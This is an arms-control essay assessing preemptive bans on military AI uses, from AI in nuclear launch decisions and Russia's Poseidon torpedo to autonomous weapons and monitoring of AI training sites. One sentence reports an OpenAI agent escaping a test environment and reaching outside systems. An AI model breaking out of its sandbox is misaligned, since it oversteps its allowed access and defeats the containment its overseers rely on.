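The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". "Initiate" is a slightly odd verb here, because an early-warning computer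 that sounds an alarm could be said to initiate a decision, and computers have been doing that for decades. The Assembly presumably meant that a system must not make the decision itself.

The resolution is not legally binding and allows AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all nuclear-armed, voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

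After the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the draft in October, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of Britain and the United States, objected that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments also repeated their 2022 formula. If that formula means what it appears to mean, they already accept most of what the Assembly demanded, and the preamble quotes the French and British version of it. The preamble also mentions a benefit of AI, but only for nuclear disarmament, and the three governments probably had other benefits in mind.

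The resolution's broader scope is a more likely explanation, though they did not give it. Their formula lets them choose which actions are critical, while the resolution covers the whole command system and asks governments to publish how they keep it under control. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct.

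Russia gave fuller reasons, according to the machine transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any such discussion, which should cover strategic stability as a whole. He called the draft premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to "varied interpretations". Russia has made the same complaint about autonomous weapons. The complaint is weaker here, because governments can agree that a president must give the order without first agreeing on a definition of AI.

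In its explanation (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025), India said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve nuclear command and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. According to RSIS, Pakistan thought the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear powers run those systems.

Some supporters also had doubts. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the resolution did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular. Egypt regretted how much Mexico had conceded in seeking agreement, since the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back".

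The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. Campaigners want a treaty, not just another resolution. In July 2026 a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders adopted the Rome Declaration, which called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Governments would probably disagree about what counts as "reckless", because each would consider its own integration careful.

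### Perimeter

A ban on letting machines order a nuclear launch does well on the presence test because only nine governments would have to agree, none has declared such a system, and civilians would lose nothing.

The governments would give up the option of retaliation that no attack could prevent. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States develop an automated response system based on AI, because faster and stealthier missiles were leaving the president too little time to respond. The problem is real, but there are older solutions. An enemy can't easily find a missile submarine at sea, so its crew can wait for orders. Each British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and these are kept locked in safes on board. Automatic launch is therefore a little like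 the orbital bomb, which would have duplicated what existing missiles could already do. The older solutions help less if a country has few submarines or doubts that its own would survive.

The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision. Its Perimeter system entered service in 1985, and accounts by former Soviet officers describe how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
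2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shaking ground and radiation.
3. If the sensors detected explosions and the links to the General Staff had gone dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers chose to act, they fired special rockets that flew over the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

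Machines therefore did the sensing, much of the assessment and the transmission, while people made the decision. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version without the officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Some writers believe it can work without anyone in the bunker, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether they are right.

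A treaty that only kept AI out of launch decisions could miss a system like Perimeter. RSIS uses "AI" for systems that learn from large amounts of data, as opposed to those that follow rules their programmers wrote, and Perimeter, as the officers described it, followed rules. Under that definition, the treaty would allow a machine that fired whenever its sensors registered explosions and the telephone lines were dead. It would be better to ban any launch that no person has ordered, whatever the software.

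### The order and the advice

It is usually easier to tell whether a person ordered a nuclear strike than whether a person chose a drone's target, because an operator can leave the choice of target partly to a machine. An order given in advance is harder to classify. A president could instruct a machine to launch if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders, then argue that a person had made the decision and the machine had only carried it out. Negotiators could exclude this by requiring that a person give the order after learning of the attack. The British letters would meet that condition, because a submarine commander would have to judge what had happened before acting on them.

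The advice that leads to the order has no comparable boundary. Software might clean up a radar signal, label the object that produced it, estimate the chance of an attack, rank the possible responses and recommend the top one. Each of these tasks influences the president a little more than the one before. A ban that covered only recommendations would still allow software to estimate that an attack was "97 percent likely", which might influence the president just as much.

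The deployment test gives a mixed result. Removing the crews who turn the keys would mean rebuilding equipment at hundreds of silos, but a state could leave them in place and give a program access to the codes that authenticate an order. That change might involve one command centre and a few technicians. The crews would then obey a valid message without knowing that no president had sent it. People would still carry out every step of the launch, as Congress requires, but a machine would have made the decision.

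Outsiders would not see any of this, so the ban fails the visibility test. Perimeter required new rockets, a bunker and test flights, yet it had been in service for eight years when the American researcher Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993. A program added to an existing command network would be even harder to notice. Nuclear powers are also unlikely to admit inspectors, because anyone who understood the network well enough to rule out a hidden program might also learn how to jam the network or forge an order.

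### Would a ban be worthless without verification?

The United States accepted the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections because one hidden bomb would have given the Soviet Union little advantage and a large force would have been visible. Only the first reason applies fairly well to a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions; the second does not apply.

Secretly automating the launch order would barely help a country planning to strike first, since its leaders could take their time and give the order themselves. Automation would help more with retaliation, because a machine might respond faster than the leaders or still work after they had been killed. Retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy expects it, so a government that automated its response for deterrence would have good reason to announce it. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret.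 One explanation from people who worked on it is that it reassured Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation would follow a real attack even if they waited. Neither deterring an attack nor reassuring Soviet leaders would have given Moscow an advantage that Washington needed to match.

A rival that broke the ban would mainly increase the risk of accidents, for itself as well as for everyone else. That would give other governments no reason to let AI make their own launch decisions. Cheating on a ban on autonomous drones, by contrast, could win a battle. The lack of verification is therefore a serious weakness in a ban on AI launch decisions, but probably not enough to make the ban fail.

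A ban could be worth negotiating even if no government now has a reason to break it. The objection that such a ban is unnecessary has some force, but governments' reasons can change. If missiles get faster, or a government loses confidence in its submarines, it may see a reason to automate the launch decision, and its officers could then cite the treaty against doing so. An agreement might also be easier to reach now than after one country has built such a system and come to depend on it.

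The case for a rule limiting AI advice is much weaker. Armed forces expect real benefits from AI in early warning, so they would have a motive to interpret the rule loosely. Outsiders could not tell whether the officers in a warning centre were still judging the evidence for themselves.

### When a person only approves

The main objection to all the promises of human control is that a president could approve a machine's recommendation and still satisfy every statement in the table, even with only six minutes to decide and no adviser able to check the machine's confident assessment. RSIS warns that people under pressure may rely too much on such recommendations because they can seem more objective than human ones. It adds that there is little data for training or testing these systems, because nuclear command is so sensitive, and that an enemy could corrupt the data there is.

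Some arithmetic shows how good equipment can still give bad advice. If $p$ is the chance of an attack on a given day, $d$ the chance that a sensor detects a real attack and $f$ the chance that it gives a false alarm that day, then the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

With invented values of one in a million for $p$, 99 percent for $d$ and one in 10,000 for $f$, an alarm from this sensor would be real only about 1 percent of the time, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

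The United States looks for confirmation from a second type of sensor, for example by using radar to check a satellite's warning. If the second sensor is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 99 percent.

Now suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, and that one time in ten, a mistake about the first leads it to make a matching mistake about the second. False double alarms become a thousand times more common, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 9 percent. The president would still hear that two sensors agreed. An officer in Petrov's position could do little about it without a way to examine each sensor's data separately.

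The same formula supports the argument that AI could make warning safer. If a model cut one sensor's false alarms to a tenth, the chance that an alarm from that sensor was real would rise from about 1 percent to 9 percent, and there would be far fewer alarms. A complete ban on AI in early warning could therefore do harm. But the software would need to make fewer mistakes without reducing the independence of sources that are supposed to check each other, and no treaty could easily define that.

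The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes minimum conditions for real control. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The first condition is easy to promise but will become less useful as more sensors use AI, because almost every assessment will then be labelled as AI-produced. The second requires people who can still read the raw data, and a military that trusts its software may stop training them.

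The network also supports the Rome Declaration's call for "fail-safe reviews", in which each nuclear power repeatedly examines its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised launch. Reviewers would check whether anyone could corrupt the data and whether people could still interrupt an automated process. The reviews are realistic because governments could do them without showing anything to a rival, though the rival would then have to trust their account of the results. The network also wants barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions they don't need. It cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems, but notes that this does not show such a model could break into nuclear command.

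Its other proposals aim to give leaders more time. Hotlines let them ask each other what is happening, and advance notice of exercises makes a false alarm less likely. De-alerting, or making weapons slower to launch, would give them the most time. If a country stored its warheads apart from its missiles, no program could start a nuclear war in minutes, because people would first have to mount the warheads on the missiles.

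De-alerting would also be easier to check than software. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles, until the visits stopped in 2020. The inspectors could also have confirmed that a missile carried none. But if warheads were stored separately, the two countries could no longer fire their silo missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them, and neither has been willing to give up that ability.

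## Do any other unfielded uses of AI resemble a closable domain?

Governments have come closer to ruling out machine-ordered nuclear launches than to ruling out any other military use of AI. Four other candidates share at least one feature with Antarctica, orbit or the seabed. Uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons are large objects that outsiders can count. Conventional weapons that choose their own targets in orbit or on the seabed would occupy a physical place. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid a clear purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does. The largest AI training sites are the nearest thing AI has to a territory, though they aren't weapons.

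### Nuclear weapons with nobody aboard

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo, 24 metres long and powered by a small reactor. President Putin revealed it in 2018 as a weapon that could cross an ocean by itself and strike the American coast. It reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometres and can dive to 1,000 metres (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*).

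Russia has tested Poseidon but apparently hasn't fielded it. In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a time. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues wrote in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that it was not believed to be operational as of March 2026 and that delivery was planned for 2027. In July Putin told sailors that the work was in its final stage (Petrov, *The Poseidon Underwater Drone Will Soon Go on Combat Duty*, 2026). On 17 August the *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a new class built to carry Poseidon, left its shipyard for sea trials, six years after it was due to enter service. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *Tests of Russia's Poseidon Advance* (2026) that Russian experts expect the first patrols before 2030. A preemptive ban may therefore still be possible for a few years, although Russia has reportedly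 produced a first batch.

A ban on uncrewed nuclear vehicles would need a careful definition, because every nuclear missile flies without a crew. The main difference between a missile and the Poseidon torpedo is how long each travels after launch. A missile from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour. Poseidon would need three to four days to cover its full range at its claimed speed of 110 to 130 kilometres an hour. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so an order to turn back might never reach it. Pedrozo (2023), in *Nuclear Torpedo Drones and Their Legality in War*, writes that remote communications and onboard automation would control the torpedo after launch. The automation would probably control it for most of the voyage.

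Poseidon might also spend long periods alone before anyone ordered an attack. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert whom Phoenix quotes, said that it could wait motionless in the ocean and set off when it received a signal. Unlike a submarine, Poseidon would have no crew aboard to question the order. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine officer Vasili Arkhipov reportedly talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

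Negotiators could ban Poseidon itself, or ban only the stationing of nuclear weapons at sea without a crew. Under the narrower rule, Russia could keep its torpedoes aboard submarines, just as the Outer Space Treaty let the superpowers keep missiles that pass through space. The rule would have to exempt weapons already on their way to a target, but its boundary would otherwise be fairly clear, because it would depend only on whether a nuclear weapon at sea had people with it.

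The Seabed Treaty may already cover part of this. If a waiting Poseidon counts as a weapon, resting it on the ocean floor beyond the twelve-mile coastal zone would look like emplacing it. But during the treaty's negotiation, American officials considered a vehicle able to move through the water to be a ship, even while it lay on the bottom. *Russian nuclear torpedoes*, an Australian analysis in The Strategist, raises the similar question of whether a vessel that is itself a weapon has a ship's right to pass through foreign coastal waters. The treaty would not cover a torpedo that hovered above the seabed.

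The coastal zone creates another gap. Hertie School's *Security Tech Brief* mentions a possible seabed-launched version of Poseidon, sometimes called Skif, and a support ship that could help deploy it. Russia could lawfully place Skif on the seabed within twelve miles of its own shore, and New York would still be within the reported range because it is less than 9,000 kilometres by sea from Murmansk.

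Outsiders can count the submarines that carry Poseidon fairly well, because satellites can photograph the shipyard and the naval base in Kamchatka. Kristensen and colleagues expect three or four of these submarines, each reportedly able to hold six torpedoes, so together they could carry 18 to 24. It would be much harder to find a torpedo at sea or establish what it was carrying. Russian officials present Poseidon as able to carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, according to a Chatham House report cited by Asia Times.

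Inspectors solved a similar problem under the 1987 missile treaty. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Poseidon's reactor would complicate such a measurement, because a reactor that has run also emits radiation.

Russia would lose most from a ban on the weapon itself. Two dozen Poseidon torpedoes add little to a stockpile that Kristensen and colleagues estimate at 4,400 warheads, so Russia has a substitute, as both superpowers did in 1967. But the Kremlin also sees Poseidon as leverage over the United States, according to Carnegie India (2026). It traces the weapon to Putin's warning in 2001 that Russia would answer American missile defences with nuclear weapons that don't follow a missile's path. The analyst Igor Korotchenko told TASS, Russia's state news agency, that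 no treaty restricted Poseidon and that this gave Washington a further reason to prolong New START, which nevertheless expired in February 2026.

North Korea would lose a weapon too. In 2023 it paraded a torpedo drone, probably a Haeil, with an estimated range of about 1,000 kilometres. At 4.6 knots, the average speed Pedrozo gives, it would take about five days to travel that far.

Pedrozo, a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that both weapons are probably illegal already. He describes their purpose as sending a radioactive tsunami onto an enemy's coast, which would break the 1977 convention on environmental warfare. His argument depends partly on whether an underwater explosion could send such a wave ashore. American research in the 1960s suggested that these waves would lose much of their energy by breaking on the continental shelf. The convention would be harder to apply to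 a torpedo that destroyed a port by blast and fallout alone.

### Weapons that choose targets in orbit and on the seabed

The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty do not ban conventional weapons from orbit or the seabed, so a ban on those that choose their own targets could build on the existing rules for both places. In orbit, the main case is the American plan for interceptors that would destroy missiles soon after launch, part of the Golden Dome missile defence programme that President Trump announced in January 2025. The Space Force awarded contracts for prototypes later that year, but neither the contracts nor Air Force Secretary Meink's remark about flight-ready hardware means that an interceptor is in orbit.

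These interceptors would have to work with very little human help, because the engines of a solid-fuel long-range missile burn for only about three minutes. Suppose that sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track a launch, and that an interceptor needs two minutes to fly 600 kilometres to the missile. That leaves 15 seconds for a decision. An officer who took 45 seconds would leave the interceptor only 90 seconds to fly, and at the same speed it would reach only 450 kilometres. The area that one satellite can defend grows with the square of its reach, so the United States would need about

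$$\left(\frac{600}{450}\right)^2 \approx 1.8$$

times as many satellites to keep one within range. The figures are illustrative, but the expense of waiting for a person would be real. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years.

A rule that allowed interceptors but required a person to approve each shot would have the same problem as the rule for drones, because allowed and banned interceptors would differ only in their software. A ban on all interceptors in orbit would be easier to define and check. A useful defence would need hundreds or thousands of satellites, which other states could track, and the Pentagon would want to test it against real missiles in flight.

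A small number of interceptors would be easier to hide, because companies already operate thousands of communications satellites. Danagoulian's neutron detector would not help, since it detects uranium and a conventional interceptor has none. Brian Weeden of the Aerospace Corporation told Live Science that any workable system for inspecting satellites would need the cooperation of the country that owned them.

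The United States would lose most from a ban on interceptors in orbit, while Russia and China would lose little unless they plan to build their own. Since Russia presents Poseidon as an answer to American missile defences, the United States could in theory give up orbital interceptors in exchange for Russia giving up Poseidon. Washington would be reluctant, because it wants its defences against several countries and Russia would still have thousands of other warheads. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also expresses doubt that superpower-era treaties can serve as a model now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes.

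A preemptive ban is decades too late for the seabed. In 1979 the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a mine tethered to the ocean floor and containing a torpedo. It listened for submarines and released the torpedo without human approval when a sound matched its target profile. The CCW experts' definition would probably cover it, because people had set only the characteristics of the target in advance. The Navy later retired CAPTOR but has worked on a successor called Hammerhead, and Russia and China have built mines that release torpedoes or rockets.

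More mobile weapons might follow. *Russia's Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that some American and Polish experts suspected Poseidon was a cover for something else, perhaps a submarine-hunting drone. Russia's later tests make this less likely. But if Russia built such a drone with a conventional warhead, the Seabed Treaty would allow it to wait on the ocean floor.

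A ban on all these seabed weapons would deprive large navies of some capability, but smaller coastal states might object more, because mines are a cheap way to keep a stronger fleet away.

### Weapons that look for people

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, wherever armies might use them. Reports of weapons attacking on their own remain few and unconfirmed, so such a ban might still be barely preemptive.

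The components needed to replace the pilots of the small drones that hunt soldiers in Ukraine are already common. Developers often train free object-recognition software on a public collection of photographs labelled with 80 categories of object, including "person" and "car", and similar programs run in doorbell cameras. Combining these components and making them reliable on a battlefield would be difficult, but it would require no new invention.

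The 1997 treaty on landmines offers useful wording for the boundary. It bans mines that explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the Red Cross proposal uses a similar idea. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a drone that homes in on a soldier's radio. The drone will probably kill the soldier, but its owner could claim that its target profile represents a radio. Negotiators could close this gap by also banning profiles of things that people carry, though they would then have to decide whether the ban covers motorcycles. The Red Cross would still allow attacks on tanks, even though they have human crews, because a tank is a military object and its crew can't be mistaken for passers-by.

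Examining a captured drone might not show whether its owner meant it to attack people. A drone that attacks only tanks is safer if it can recognise people nearby and hold its fire, so finding the category "person" in its software would prove nothing by itself. Detecting a person might cancel an attack or start one, and a technician could change the first response to the second by editing an instruction. The proposal therefore does badly on deployment as well as visibility.

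Russia and Ukraine would currently lose the most, because each fights large numbers of infantry under heavy jamming. Drones have made vehicles so vulnerable near the front that soldiers often move on foot, so a rule protecting people would restrict an attacker more than it would have in a war of tank columns. Israel and the United States would lose an option they might want for fighting armed groups. South Korea, which has tested sentry guns that detect people near its northern border, could keep them if an operator had to approve each shot.

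The proposal is still much narrower than some others. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that recommends banning all use of autonomous weapons independent of humans. Such a ban would cover ships' automatic missile defences.

### The largest training sites

Companies train the most advanced AI models in enormous data centres. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Memphis, Tennessee, first among those in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is about the average electricity use of nearly 800,000 American homes. Such sites already exist, so it is too late for a ban to prevent them, but an agreement could close them to secret training.

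Outsiders can learn a good deal about these places. Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite photographs, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is especially informative, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and analysts can count the fans that remove it. In April 2025 an environmental group, the Southern Environmental Law Center, flew a thermal camera over Musk's first site in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines running, though the company had applied for a permit for 15.

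It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Chips in a hot building might be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Detailed power records can help identify training, because thousands of chips in a training run tend to compute and pause together, which makes power consumption rise and fall. But these swings can damage the power grid, so operators already use batteries and software to smooth them, which would also hide the evidence of training.

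Size does make concealment difficult. The time that a training run takes is roughly

$$t = \frac{C\,e}{P}$$

where *C* is the number of calculations, *e* the energy that each one uses and *P* the power of the site. Take an illustrative run of 10²⁷ calculations at two trillionths of a joule each. At 946 megawatts it would take about 24 days. A hidden 20-megawatt site would need more than three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. But if engineers found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the calculations, the hidden site would need only about four months. A government could also divide the work among many small sites, though connecting them would slow it down.

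*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement of this type between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. AI companies and data centre operators would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if they didn't match. Chips might also use cryptography to confirm how much work they had done without revealing the training method. A domestic version already exists in part, since the European Union requires developers to notify regulators of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

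The agreement would provide warning but not limit what anyone built. Daley assumes both governments expect the competition to continue and prefer not to be surprised. If one of them thought a short lead would bring lasting dominance, it would have little reason to reveal when it started a large run.

Civilian users make stricter limits difficult. A single site may serve scientists, businesses and an intelligence agency at once, so nobody could shut it down as a military installation. American and Chinese AI companies would lose most from a cap on training, along with the governments that expect to benefit from their work. Having to declare large training runs would burden them much less, but monitors could still learn secrets such as how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work and how a company organises its research. They could also store the data and analyse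 it later with better AI.

Daley thinks these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying will restrict what monitors see, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. He wants engineers on both sides to test beforehand what a monitoring system can detect and which secrets it exposes. Scientists did similar work for two decades before the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, but AI is changing too fast for this work to take that long.

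Once a model has been trained, the training site matters much less. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in under 15 minutes. Daley says that a system provides information but no warning if it catches a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model. Companies can also improve a finished model without a new training run by giving it more computing time for each answer.

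Monitoring training sites is also a poor way to control most of the weapons discussed so far. A program that recognises tanks or people can run on a drone's own processor, and an army could train it on a small number of chips. Monitoring the largest sites would give warning about the most capable general-purpose models, but an autonomous drone can work without such a model.

### Eight cases against the four tests

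The table rates each case as good, fair or poor for a preemptive ban. The three historical rows describe conditions when governments signed the treaties, and the other rows describe conditions in late 2026.

| Case | Boundary | Visibility | Presence | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military activity in Antarctica | Good: a line at 60 degrees south | Good: inspectors can go anywhere | Good: research stations and no fighting forces | Fair: some acts depend on their purpose |
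| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Good: objects stay in orbit or come down | Fair: one bomb could hide, a large force could not | Good: two space powers with missiles as a substitute | Good: a launch, despite the dispute over partial orbits |
| Nuclear weapons on the deep seabed | Good: twelve miles from shore | Fair: dark water, but conspicuous building work | Good: no nuclear installations | Good: ships must put a launcher in place |
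| AI ordering a nuclear launch | Good: a person gives the order or doesn't | Poor: secret software in secret networks | Good: nine governments, none with a declared system | Fair: may need only access to the launch codes |
| Uncrewed nuclear vehicles | Fair: must exclude ordinary missiles | Fair: submarines are countable, torpedoes at sea are not | Fair: Russia is close to fielding one | Good: a crew must release the weapon |
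| Conventional weapons in orbit or on the seabed that choose targets | Fair: a clear place, but an unclear degree of autonomy | Poor: a large force is visible, its software is not | Poor: weapons already in orbit, torpedo mines since 1979 | Fair: a launch is distinct, a software change is not |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Fair: a clear purpose with some difficult cases | Poor: the same software can spare people or attack them | Poor: armies at war have the parts and want the weapon | Poor: one changed instruction may be enough |
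| Secret training at the largest AI sites | Fair: a threshold that new methods make obsolete | Fair: the site is visible, its work is not | Poor: companies and their customers fill the sites | Fair: a large run is distinct, copying a model is not |

Many of these scores are judgements. The presence score for uncrewed nuclear vehicles, for example, depends on what the ban would cover. It would drop to poor if the aim were to abolish Poseidon, because Russia has spent at least a decade on the weapon and has reportedly built some, but it could rise to good if the ban covered only crewless patrols, which no country is known to have begun.

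A sceptic might also give the boundary of nuclear launch a lower score. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that governments have no agreed definitions or means of accountability behind their promises of human control. This objection matters less for a rule that covers only the launch order itself. Perry World House suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than elsewhere in either field.

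For training sites, the disagreement is mostly about visibility. An engineer who trusted built-in reporting of chip workloads would raise the visibility score to good, while one who expected efficient training at small hidden sites would lower it to poor.

The historical scores are probably higher because of hindsight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who objected to an uninspected ban in 1962, would have rated orbit poor on visibility and at best fair on presence.
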